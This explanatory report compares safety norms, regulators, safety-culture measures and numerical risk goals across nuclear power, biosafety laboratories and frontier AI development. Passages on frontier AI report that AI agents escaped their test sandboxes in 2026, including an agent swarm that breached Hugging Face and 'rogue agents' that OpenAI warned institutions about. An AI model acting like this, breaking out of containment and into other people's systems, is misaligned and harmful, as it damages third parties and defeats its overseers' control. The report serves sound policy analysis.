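# Risk-management norms in nuclear power, high-containment laboratories and frontier AI development

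## Three kinds of dangerous work and who oversees them

Risk-management norms are the rules and habits that people who do dangerous work use to keep accidents rare and small. Operators of nuclear power plants and scientists who handle dangerous pathogens have developed theirs over several decades. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, began only a few years ago, and much of their risk management is so far voluntary. Although the three kinds of work have little in common technically, a mistake in any of them can injure people outside the workplace who never agreed to the danger and may not have known about it.

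### What can go wrong

A power reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in its fuel. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so it needs cooling long after shutdown. If cooling fails, the fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material can escape. This happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, the site lost its outside electricity when transmission towers collapsed, and the emergency diesel generators started. Then the tsunami flooded the generators and switchboards. Every unit but one lost its alternating-current power, the seawater pumps stopped, and Unit 1 could no longer cool its core. According to Fukushima Prefecture, more than 160,000 residents had to leave their homes.

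On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant. The accident and the fire after it released "massive amounts" of radioactive material, according to the *Backgrounder on Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident* by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory's *Chernobyl Factsheet* (2023) cites a 2018 estimate by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, which attributed about 5,000 cases of thyroid cancer to the accident. Most of the harm fell on what are now Ukraine, Belarus and Russia.

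Laboratory accidents usually start much smaller. A worker might prick a finger through a glove, spill a culture or be bitten by an infected animal. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Working to Keep Laboratories Safe and Secure* (2025), a guide to the US scheme for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, lists these as examples of exposures that laboratories must report, along with infections acquired at work and missing stock. Who is harmed outside the laboratory depends on the agent. Smallpox passes from person to person, so a worker who goes home infected could start an outbreak. Foot-and-mouth disease would ruin farmers but not make their neighbours ill, and the toxin ricin does not spread at all. Contagious agents multiply as they spread, unlike radioactive material from a reactor, which thins out as it travels.

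Training a frontier AI model means running enormous quantities of data through a large computing cluster until the model acquires useful abilities, not all of which its developer can predict. The developer tests the model to find out what it can do, often running it as an agent, software that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools. The tests normally run in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. An agent may get out of the sandbox and into other people's systems, as happened in 2026. A thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it with no safeguards. Or the company may release a model that gives some customer real help with an attack. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for catastrophic risk, dates from December 2023 and tracked four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy,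 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The people harmed outside an AI company might be the owners of a hacked server or, in the cases that worry developers most, anyone whom a large cyberattack or an engineered pathogen could reach. AI and laboratory work overlap in the case of engineered pathogens. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological threats, covers the biological risks of general-purpose AI models and the regulation of laboratories in one chapter on prevention.

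The evidence of danger is stronger for nuclear power than for frontier AI development. Reactors have melted down and exploded, and epidemiologists have measured some of the health effects. No accident in AI development has yet done harm on that scale. The case for treating AI development as comparably dangerous rests on what models have done in tests and on forecasts about future models.

### Hazard and risk

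A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a reactor core, a pathogen or a highly capable AI agent. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A vial of smallpox virus is the same hazard in a locked freezer as on an open bench, but the risk is much higher on the bench.

Most safety norms reduce the risk from a hazard without removing the hazard itself, because the work depends on it. A nuclear plant, for example, cannot run without a core. Sometimes a government decides to remove the hazard instead, and the choice between the two approaches becomes a political dispute. In July 2026 the US government announced an end to federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more harmful or more transmissible. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published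 by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports the response of Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology. He said the country should instead spend on facilities and training so that scientists can do such research safely, and that prohibition carries its own risk because the research helps to detect and treat disease.

The simplest way to put a number on risk is to multiply:

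expected harm per year = probability of the accident in a year × harm if it happens

If an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year and would injure a thousand people, its expected harm is one injury a year, the same as for an activity that reliably injures one person every year. Few people would regard the two as equally acceptable, but the difference is lost when probability and harm are multiplied together, so safety rules for reactors address rare and very large accidents separately.

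The formula also needs a probability, which some of the three fields can estimate better than others. In nuclear power, engineers have long records of how often pumps and generators fail. Biosafety records are thin. In an interview for *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023), an expert described much of the field as "flying ~blind" because it lacked basic figures such as incidents per laboratory per year. AI developers have an even shorter record, and each new model may behave in ways that its predecessor's record does not predict.

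### Laws, funding conditions, standards and promises

Rules vary widely in legal force. A law binds everyone who does the activity it covers, regardless of who funds it, and the state can punish violations. Agencies add regulations, which are also binding and spell out how to comply. Hadshar distinguishes these from guidance, which explains how to meet a regulation and is "not legally binding, but risky to ignore".

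A funding condition binds only those who take the money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, attaches safety requirements to its grants. Under the draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), an institution that accepts any NIH funding would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including work that somebody else pays for. For institutions with no NIH funding, the agency can only ask for ideas on "encouraging voluntary compliance". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* identifies the same gap in a federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and looks to Congress to close it. Hadshar wrote in 2023 that, as a consequence of such gaps, a rich American could lawfully build a pathogenic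 flu in the basement, so long as the purpose was peaceful.

A professional standard is a statement of good practice that a field agrees on. The main American one for laboratories is the manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which sets out four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 for the least dangerous work to BSL-4 for the most. "High-containment" usually means BSL-3 and BSL-4. The manual is voluntary, but a funder can make following such a standard a condition of a grant.

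A company's promise is weaker still, because the company can usually withdraw it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control highly capable AI before anyone built it. The next year the team's two leaders left and the company dissolved it. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, one of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that the team had been "struggling for compute". No outside body was responsible for checking whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

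Voluntary rules may also work. When NIH issued its first safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, companies that chose to follow them may have complied better than the universities that had to. Paul Berg, one of the biologists who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists worked out early precautions for such research, believed that they did. Hadshar is only 60 per cent confident in the general claim that voluntary compliance is sometimes higher than mandatory compliance, and suggests that the companies had more money and feared liability more. If so, the guidelines worked for companies partly because of liability law. Supporters and critics both thought the guidelines helped prevent legislation, which was one reason scientists wanted them.

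### The overseers

Congress created the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 as an independent agency. The NRC says it oversees civilian reactors and other uses of nuclear material through licensing, inspection and enforcement. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear activities (NRC 2012), whereas the NRC only regulates. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has legal authority over safety and security at 36 licensed sites, according to its *Our role*. The energy department has been the ONR's government sponsor since 1 August 2026, but the ONR's *Working with government* states that the regulator keeps "sole statutory authority for regulatory decisions".

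The strictest overseer of laboratories in the United States is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. It regulates 63 select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories may hold. In 2024 it had 230 registered entities, more than a third of them academic. It can inspect them unannounced and suspend or revoke their registration. The NIH Guidelines, which descend from the 1976 document, apply to research with engineered DNA and RNA at institutions that NIH supports. Each of these institutions must have an institutional biosafety committee, a local panel that reviews experiments under the Guidelines. NIH (2026) proposes to replace the Guidelines with a policy that would cover nearly all biohazards to human health, engineered or not. NIH both funds the research and writes its safety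 rules, a conflict of interest that Hadshar notes and that Congress removed from nuclear regulation half a century ago.

No single set of these rules covers every laboratory. A laboratory may come under the select agent rules because of the agents or toxins it holds, under the NIH Guidelines because of who funds its institution, under both, or under neither. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 12 agencies whether they tracked the total number of high-containment laboratories (*High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, 2007). Two years later it concluded that no federal agency knew the number. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* repeats that finding and adds that, even where federal oversight applied, it was "duplicative, fragmented, and dependent on self-policing".

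Those findings are old, but the structure has not changed much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) still describes responsibilities scattered across dozens of agencies, and quotes a 2026 Senate bill to the same effect. Britain, by contrast, requires central approval for a new high-containment laboratory, according to *The Scientist*'s report on one of GAO's studies, and Canada and China have each passed a single overarching law.

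Frontier AI has several overseers, none with powers like the NRC's. Developers write and apply their own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's. Some US states, including California and New York, have passed laws for the largest developers. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that offer general-purpose models there. Companies and governments have also made voluntary agreements, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers signed around the 2024 Seoul summit. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to train a frontier model.

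The fields also differ in liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Nuclear operators are covered by special statutes, such as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 in the United States, while laboratories and AI developers mostly face ordinary negligence law. The table summarizes the three fields, using mainly American examples for reactors and laboratories.

| | Nuclear power | High-containment laboratories | Frontier AI |
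|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | An explicit concern of regulators | Varies by institution | Varies by company |
| Permission | Licence to build and operate | Registration for select agents; committee approval at NIH-funded institutions | Mostly the company's own decision |
| Inspection | Government inspectors | Government inspectors for select agents; little elsewhere | Mostly testers the company invites; some EU powers |
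| Reporting | Legal duty | Duty for select agents and NIH-funded institutions | Some legal duties; much voluntary |
| Liability | Special statutes, with capped payments | Mostly ordinary law | Mostly ordinary law, little tested |

### Civil power and weapons

"Nuclear" here refers to the people who design, run and inspect civil nuclear power stations, not to weapons or arms control, which are the subject of most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four problem areas, only one of which was domestic safety regulation. The others were the early history of the technology, international security, and international institutions and agreements. Work in those three areas includes proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy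 Agency and for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a deterrence scheme that adapts the Cold War logic of mutual assured destruction.

British regulation separates nuclear safety, security and safeguards fairly clearly. According to the Institute for Government, safety protects people and the environment from nuclear risks, security guards against threats such as terrorism and sabotage, and safeguards ensure that material from civil programmes is used only for peaceful purposes. Safeguards are part of weapons control, and the norms that people now propose for AI companies come mainly from safety, with some from security.

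The boundary affects which objections to the analogy matter. Critics often point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. That is a reason not to copy an arms treaty, but it is a weaker objection to a comparison with power stations, which are commercial businesses selling something nearly everyone uses. Other differences that Hatz collects, such as the speed and uncertainty of AI development and the disagreement over how large its risks are, apply to the civil comparison as well.

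The comparison between AI development and civil nuclear power became prominent in 2026, after AI agents got out of their test environments. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Staff at several other leading AI companies had warned of catastrophic risks in the preceding weeks, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down.

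## Safety culture

David Robinson's main complaint about OpenAI was that its "culture is broken". In nuclear power, "safety culture" has a fairly exact meaning, which is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether safety takes priority when it conflicts with speed or cost. The idea came out of the investigation of Chernobyl.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first used the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. It defined the term in 1991, in a report known as INSAG-4. The IAEA later defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals" that gives safety the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority" (quoted in Gill, 2022, *The development of safety culture in the nuclear industry*). INSAG-4 divided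 responsibility among policymakers, managers and individual workers. Managers had to provide enough time, training and staff, while workers had to bring a "questioning attitude", which meant asking before a job whether they understood it and what could go wrong.

In 1992 the advisory group revised its account of the Chernobyl accident, putting more of the blame on the reactor's design and finding a weak safety culture throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, ran and regulated reactors. The Chernobyl operators had withdrawn more control rods than their rules allowed, which left the reactor unstable. But an accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad in 1975 had already exposed some of the design's weaknesses, and according to Gill the Chernobyl staff did not know what had caused that accident. Engineers at another plant, Ignalina, noticed a design flaw in 1983, and nobody corrected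 it.

The NRC's own definition, set out in a 2011 policy statement, is the values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit together "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The statement is not legally binding. The NRC listed nine traits of a healthy culture: leaders' values and actions, personal accountability, a questioning attitude, communication, work processes, continuous learning, finding and fixing problems, a respectful workplace, and an environment for raising concerns. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body that rates American plants, published a nearly identical list in 2012, with decision-making as a tenth trait.

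Much of that list would suit any decent employer, but the details are more demanding. Under decision-making, INPO expects people to establish that an action is safe before they take it, so nobody has to prove it unsafe to stop it. An environment for raising concerns is one where staff can do so "without fear of retaliation, intimidation, harassment or discrimination", in the wording Gill gives.

### Rules, morale and research teams

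A company can follow its rules closely and still have a poor safety culture. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in a vessel called the pressurizer and concluded that the system had too much water. They had been trained to keep that vessel from filling, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and the core partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated found a "preoccupation with rules and regulations", as Gill quotes it, and a belief that meeting them would guarantee safety.

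In 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, broke the rules by mixing uranium in steel buckets and pouring it into a tank whose shape allowed a chain reaction to start. They did this because it was faster than using the approved equipment, which was awkward. Two of the workers died. Neither the company nor the officials who licensed the plant had thought such an accident credible. Workers who understood why the approved vessel was shaped as it was would have had a reason to put up with the inconvenience.

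Safety culture also differs from good morale. People who like their jobs and trust their managers may stop looking for trouble, especially after a long run without accidents. The Three Mile Island commission thought this had happened across the whole nuclear industry, where years without a serious incident had turned a belief that plants were safe into a conviction. Morale still matters indirectly, because workers who feel that nobody listens to them are less likely to speak up.

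AI companies are more likely to confuse a safety culture with a safety research team. Researchers may learn how to test a model for dangerous abilities or make it more obedient, but the rest of the company may still launch on schedule regardless of what they find. OpenAI's Superalignment team was one such team. Safety culture depends most on the priorities of the people who set launch dates, allocate computers and configure test environments, few of whom have "safety" in their job titles.

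### How to measure it

INSAG-4 acknowledged that attitudes are intangible but held that they leave tangible signs, which an assessor can look for. Assessors mainly survey workers, interview them, and look for patterns in inspection findings. NRC inspectors who find a fault at a plant can also record which weakness in the plant's habits contributed to it, and if the same weakness recurs, the agency can ask the company to assess its safety culture. Surveys are cheap and reach many people, but workers may give the answers they think their managers want. Inspection findings are harder to fake, but they come after something has gone wrong.

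Safety culture scores are of little use unless they go with safer operation. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes examined this in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (2014). They compared each site's safety record with its scores on an INPO survey, which 2,876 people answered at 63 sites, nearly every nuclear site in the country. Sites with better scores tended to have better records, but the correlations were modest and varied with the aspect of culture and the measure of performance. They were also more consistent for performance in the same period than for later performance.

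With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A correlation that size accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between sites (0.25 squared), so a statistically significant result can still be of little help in predicting which plant will have trouble. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because workers may rate their plant's culture lower after a bad year. No plant in the sample had anything like a meltdown, so the study could only relate culture to much smaller problems.

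Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a team at the University of Manchester to build a new measure of safety culture because some existing measures lacked strong evidence of validity. Shaw (2023), an inspector at the regulator, describes the work in *Development of a safety culture model and measure*. The researchers reviewed earlier models, interviewed experts and nuclear workers, and had some workers read draft questions and say aloud what they took them to mean. They tested the questionnaire on 952 people in eight organisations and then on 3,480 people in 15 of the 17 organisations that operate on Britain's nuclear sites. The final model has six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, immersion (whether people feel valued or disengaged), accountability, challenge and reporting. The full questionnaire has 60 items and the shortest version has 15.

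To check the scores against something other than workers' opinions, the team asked the regulator's inspectors to rate each organisation's safety performance. Organisations rated high scored significantly better on all six dimensions than those rated low, but only senior leadership, accountability and reporting separated the high group from the middle one. This is decent evidence that the questionnaire measures something real, but 15 organisations is a small number to divide into three groups, and inspectors' ratings are also judgements, which may reflect an organisation's reputation. Shaw recommends using the tool alongside interviews and other evidence.

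The scores were high overall, but workers rated senior leaders lower than line managers for acting consistently with what they said about safety (3.40 versus 4.28 on a scale from 1 to 5). Shaw treats this gap as something to explore, not a cause for alarm. In a company where senior leaders decide the schedule, their score would be the first one to look at.

### Davis-Besse and the federal laboratories

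In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure water around the core. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling.

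For years, staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid, and rust-coloured particles had kept clogging filters inside the containment building. Staff responded to the clogging by changing the filters more often. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later concluded that its managers had put production first and done the minimum that regulation required. In late 2001, the NRC's staff drafted an order that would have shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to spare the company the cost had influenced the decision.

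Davis-Besse lacked almost every trait on INPO's later list, which seems to vindicate the concept of safety culture. But the case also shows the concept's main weakness, which is that it can explain any accident afterwards. An investigator who already knows about the hole will easily find a bad culture around it, yet before the discovery the plant was rated a good performer on the NRC's own indicators. The concept is of limited use unless someone can detect the problem beforehand. In 2006 the NRC tried to make that possible by building safety culture into its routine oversight of plants.

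Both laboratory cases happened in 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which also helps run the Federal Select Agent Program. In June, scientists in its bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid, checked for growth after 24 hours instead of 48, and sent the material to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. About a week later, they noticed bacteria growing on a plate they had left in the incubator. The CDC had to treat about 80 staff as possibly exposed, though nobody fell ill. The CDC found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and had used a dangerous strain where a harmless one would have done.

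In the other case, a CDC influenza laboratory contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the much deadlier H5N1 and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory, where the chickens died. The poultry scientists told the CDC laboratory in May, but the CDC's leaders did not learn of it until July. The agency's investigation found that the scientist responsible had probably rushed, taking 51 minutes over work that should have taken at least 90.

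Thomas Frieden, then the CDC's director, told Congress that the agency had missed a pattern of insufficient safety culture. Outside advisers reported in 2015 that some staff feared bad consequences if they reported an accident. The CDC had expertise, and was writing and enforcing safety rules for other laboratories at the time. In the flu case, news of a deadly mix-up took six weeks to reach the director. This delay is therefore stronger evidence of a poor safety culture than the rushed work. Anyone may rush a job, but an organisation with a good safety culture would have told its director sooner.

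### OpenAI and its critics

Robinson was responsible for the safety reports that accompanied 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He was not an engineer. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, notes that Robinson was sceptical of both the grandest hopes for AI and the worst fears when he joined in 2023. When he left three and a half years later, he could no longer rule out the worst fears.

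Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the main passages of Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", finding problems once its systems are in use and then improving its guardrails, which the company calls iterative deployment. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His chief example was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes him attributing such mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He asked readers to imagine agents that behaved like ransomware gangs, never slept and locked up hospitals.

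He wrote that his colleagues at OpenAI were smart and tried to make good choices, but were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. In his time there, he never met a colleague who had kept aircraft flying safely, run a nuclear reactor without a meltdown or helped to keep the financial system from collapsing. Constantin quotes his remark that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

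Robinson wanted frontier companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error could not lead to disaster. He also wanted a new science of keeping dangerous agents under control, because the industry's measures of how well its models match human values are "coarse". He thought that rules and laws would not be enough unless the companies themselves changed, and that the stronger safety incentives needed for this had to come "from outside the company". Marshall took Robinson's later interview with the journalist Ezra Klein as a plain call for government regulation. The two positions are compatible, since a law can penalize carelessness even if it cannot change a company's culture.

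His account deserves some weight because he saw a dozen launches up close, which few outsiders have. But he can speak only for the colleagues he met, and he describes nuclear power too favorably. Nuclear operators also learned by trial and error, at Three Mile Island and again at Davis-Besse. It would be more accurate to say that they try to confine the damage from an error to the plant so that it doesn't reach a city. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, made their errors inside other people's systems.

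OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company does slow down, pausing training or holding back models when it needs to. He said it was also tightening security in its test environments and monitoring models earlier in training. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests. That put safety ahead of speed, at some cost to the company, and it counts against the simplest reading of Robinson's complaint. However, OpenAI made the decision while journalists and governments were watching it closely.

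OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, bears on another trait, the freedom to raise concerns. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement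 on safety. Bot Mutiny, whose account is based on TechCrunch's, notes that TechCrunch reported no link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right about the sensitive information, but safety culture also depends on whether the remaining workers are still willing to raise concerns. The NRC sends a plant a "chilled work environment letter" when it finds that workers have become reluctant to do so, as it did to the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2016 over the Watts Bar plant. The agency looks at what the remaining workers believe will happen to them, and they may believe the same thing whether or not a particular dismissal was fair. No regulator can send such a letter to an AI company, and whistleblower laws do more to protect the person who speaks up than to make other workers willing to speak.

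Outside groups rate AI companies, mostly on what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gathered evidence on 35 indicators for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, using public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. A panel of independent experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. In 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared companies' published policies with ordinary risk-management practice. It ranked Anthropic first with 35 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI.

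Both ratings predate the escapes of 2026, and neither measures much of a company's safety culture. A company could earn a good grade for its whistleblowing policy while its staff were afraid to use it. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant also looked fine from outside. A confidential staff survey would measure culture more directly, and the British regulator is willing to let other industries use its questionnaire for non-commercial purposes. Shaw warns that the questionnaire may give inaccurate results in a new industry unless researchers test it there first.

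### Building a culture before the accident

David Manheim, who studies risk and policy, argued in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that a safety culture will not arise in AI by itself. People who share a safety culture usually agree about the dangers, but AI developers do not. Pilots and plant operators work near the hazard every day and may be its first victims, whereas an AI engineer's mistake will probably hurt a stranger, perhaps years later. Checklists and drills help maintain a safety culture in other fields, but they are poorly suited to dangers nobody has encountered yet. AI companies also took their habits from university researchers, who value openness, and start-ups, which value speed. They do not put safety before profit as airlines do, and they seldom hire people who care about safety culture. Manheim therefore looked to audits, systematic risk analysis and red-teaming,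 in which testers deliberately attack a system, to maintain a safety culture in AI.

Robinson's essay, three years later, supports the points about hiring and speed with an insider's account. The point about routine holds less well now, because developers run the same kinds of tests on model after model and monitor their agents at work. Checks on a sandbox before a test are as repeatable as pre-flight checks on an aircraft. The point about exposure seems the hardest to answer, because an engineer whose agent breaks into somebody else's server may be embarrassed but is not physically harmed, as a nuclear worker exposed to radiation can be.

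Serious incidents can lead to safety reforms even when they cause no immediate deaths, contrary to the common view that industries take safety seriously only after people die. The American nuclear industry founded INPO within a year of Three Mile Island, to which investigators attributed no immediate deaths. The NRC changed its oversight after Davis-Besse, where nobody was hurt.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982, interviewed officers personally and imposed strict training from the beginning, without waiting for a scare to prompt him. The Navy says that it has never had a reactor accident. But Rickover had authority over design, training and operation for three decades and no commercial rival to beat, and the crews lived a few metres from the reactors. AI companies have none of these advantages. Gill observes that an organisation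 can hardly develop a healthy safety culture when the state is set on reaching a goal by a certain date, as the Soviet Union was. A race between companies may have a similar effect.

The escapes of 2026 may scare AI developers into better safety habits. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International. Bot Mutiny reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching its records for other unintended activity. These responses to a crisis are expensive, and they are better than treating only the symptoms. Whether they become habits will depend on what OpenAI does when a launch is late and no agent has escaped for a year or two. The nuclear industry's experience shows that a serious accident does not guarantee lasting caution. Workers found the hole in the reactor vessel head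 at Davis-Besse 23 years after the Three Mile Island accident.

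## How safe is safe enough, and who must show it

Even managers who put safety first have to decide when a plant is safe enough to run. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left regulators to define the term. For two decades they relied on cautious engineering assumptions, because nobody had a method to estimate how often a power reactor would have a serious accident. The first full estimate, the Reactor Safety Study, appeared in October 1975. Until then, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), regulators approved plants without directly addressing how much risk they were accepting.

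### Numerical goals for reactors

The accident at Three Mile Island made the question harder to avoid. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, proposed a trial set of numerical safety limits and goals. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 cancer deaths for a nuclear plant with the same output, and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave accidents that kill many people at once slightly more weight than they would get from multiplying probability by harm.

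The NRC adopted its safety goals in August 1986. People near a nuclear plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of making electricity. Two numbers gave "significant" a meaning:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the chance of dying in any other kind of accident.
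- For people within 10 miles, the chance of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the chance of a fatal cancer from all other causes.

At the time, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer killed about 2 in 1,000. The goals therefore come to about 5 prompt deaths per 10 million neighbours and 2 cancer deaths per million each year.

Engineers cannot easily design a pump to meet a limit on cancer deaths, so they use a measure more directly tied to the equipment. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor's fuel. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners called a figure below 1 in 10,000 a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". They had already proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The advisory committee wanted fewer than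 one core melt in ten to end in a large release, but a plant that only just met this target and the core damage benchmark would have a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times the limit the commissioners had proposed.

None of these figures is a legal limit, so a plant with an estimate of 1 in 9,000 does not lose its licence for that reason alone. The commissioners decided in 1990 that the estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough.

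Britain has an upper limit on risk as well as a goal. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear sites, treated a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as intolerable, whatever the benefits. For workers, who are paid and trained for the job, the limit was 1 in 1,000. Risks below about 1 in a million a year, a threshold close to the American goal for prompt deaths, were "broadly acceptable". Between the intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable".

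"Reasonably practicable" has a fairly exact meaning in British law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a modification would cut the chance of a £10 billion accident by 1 in 100,000 a year for 30 years. The expected saving is £3 million (£10 billion × 1/100,000 × 30). If the modification costs £5 million, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but a British regulator could still insist on it, because £5 million is not grossly disproportionate to £3 million. In a prosecution, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

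### Adding up the chances of an accident

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to compare a plant's accident risk with a benchmark like 1 in 10,000. The method combines the chances of the failures that would lead to an accident. Engineers choose an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity, and ask whether each safety system would work, which produces a branching tree of possible outcomes. In the simplified example below, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its diesel generators fail to start one time in 100, and a backup pump that runs on the reactor's own steam fails one time in 50.

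| Outside power | Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost (0.05 a year) | Start (0.99) | Not needed | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 | Safe |
| Lost (0.05 a year) | Fail (0.01) | Works (0.98) | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.00049 | Safe |
| Lost (0.05 a year) | Fail (0.01) | Fails (0.02) | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001 | Damaged |

This sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years. A real study has many trees like this one, for events such as burst pipes, fires and earthquakes. The plant's core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the branches that end in core damage.

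The multiplication is valid only if each probability is calculated given that the earlier failures have happened. Suppose a flood knocks out the power lines, the generators and the pump together once in 1,000 years. That event adds 0.001 a year, a hundred times the figure in the table. An analyst who treats the three failures as independent will miss it. The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was an event of this kind.

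Human actions, such as those of the operators at Three Mile Island, are also harder to include in the tree than pump failures. In 1987 the advisory committee wanted a separate goal for how well a plant is run, because the available methods dealt mainly with plant design. It could not say what that goal should be.

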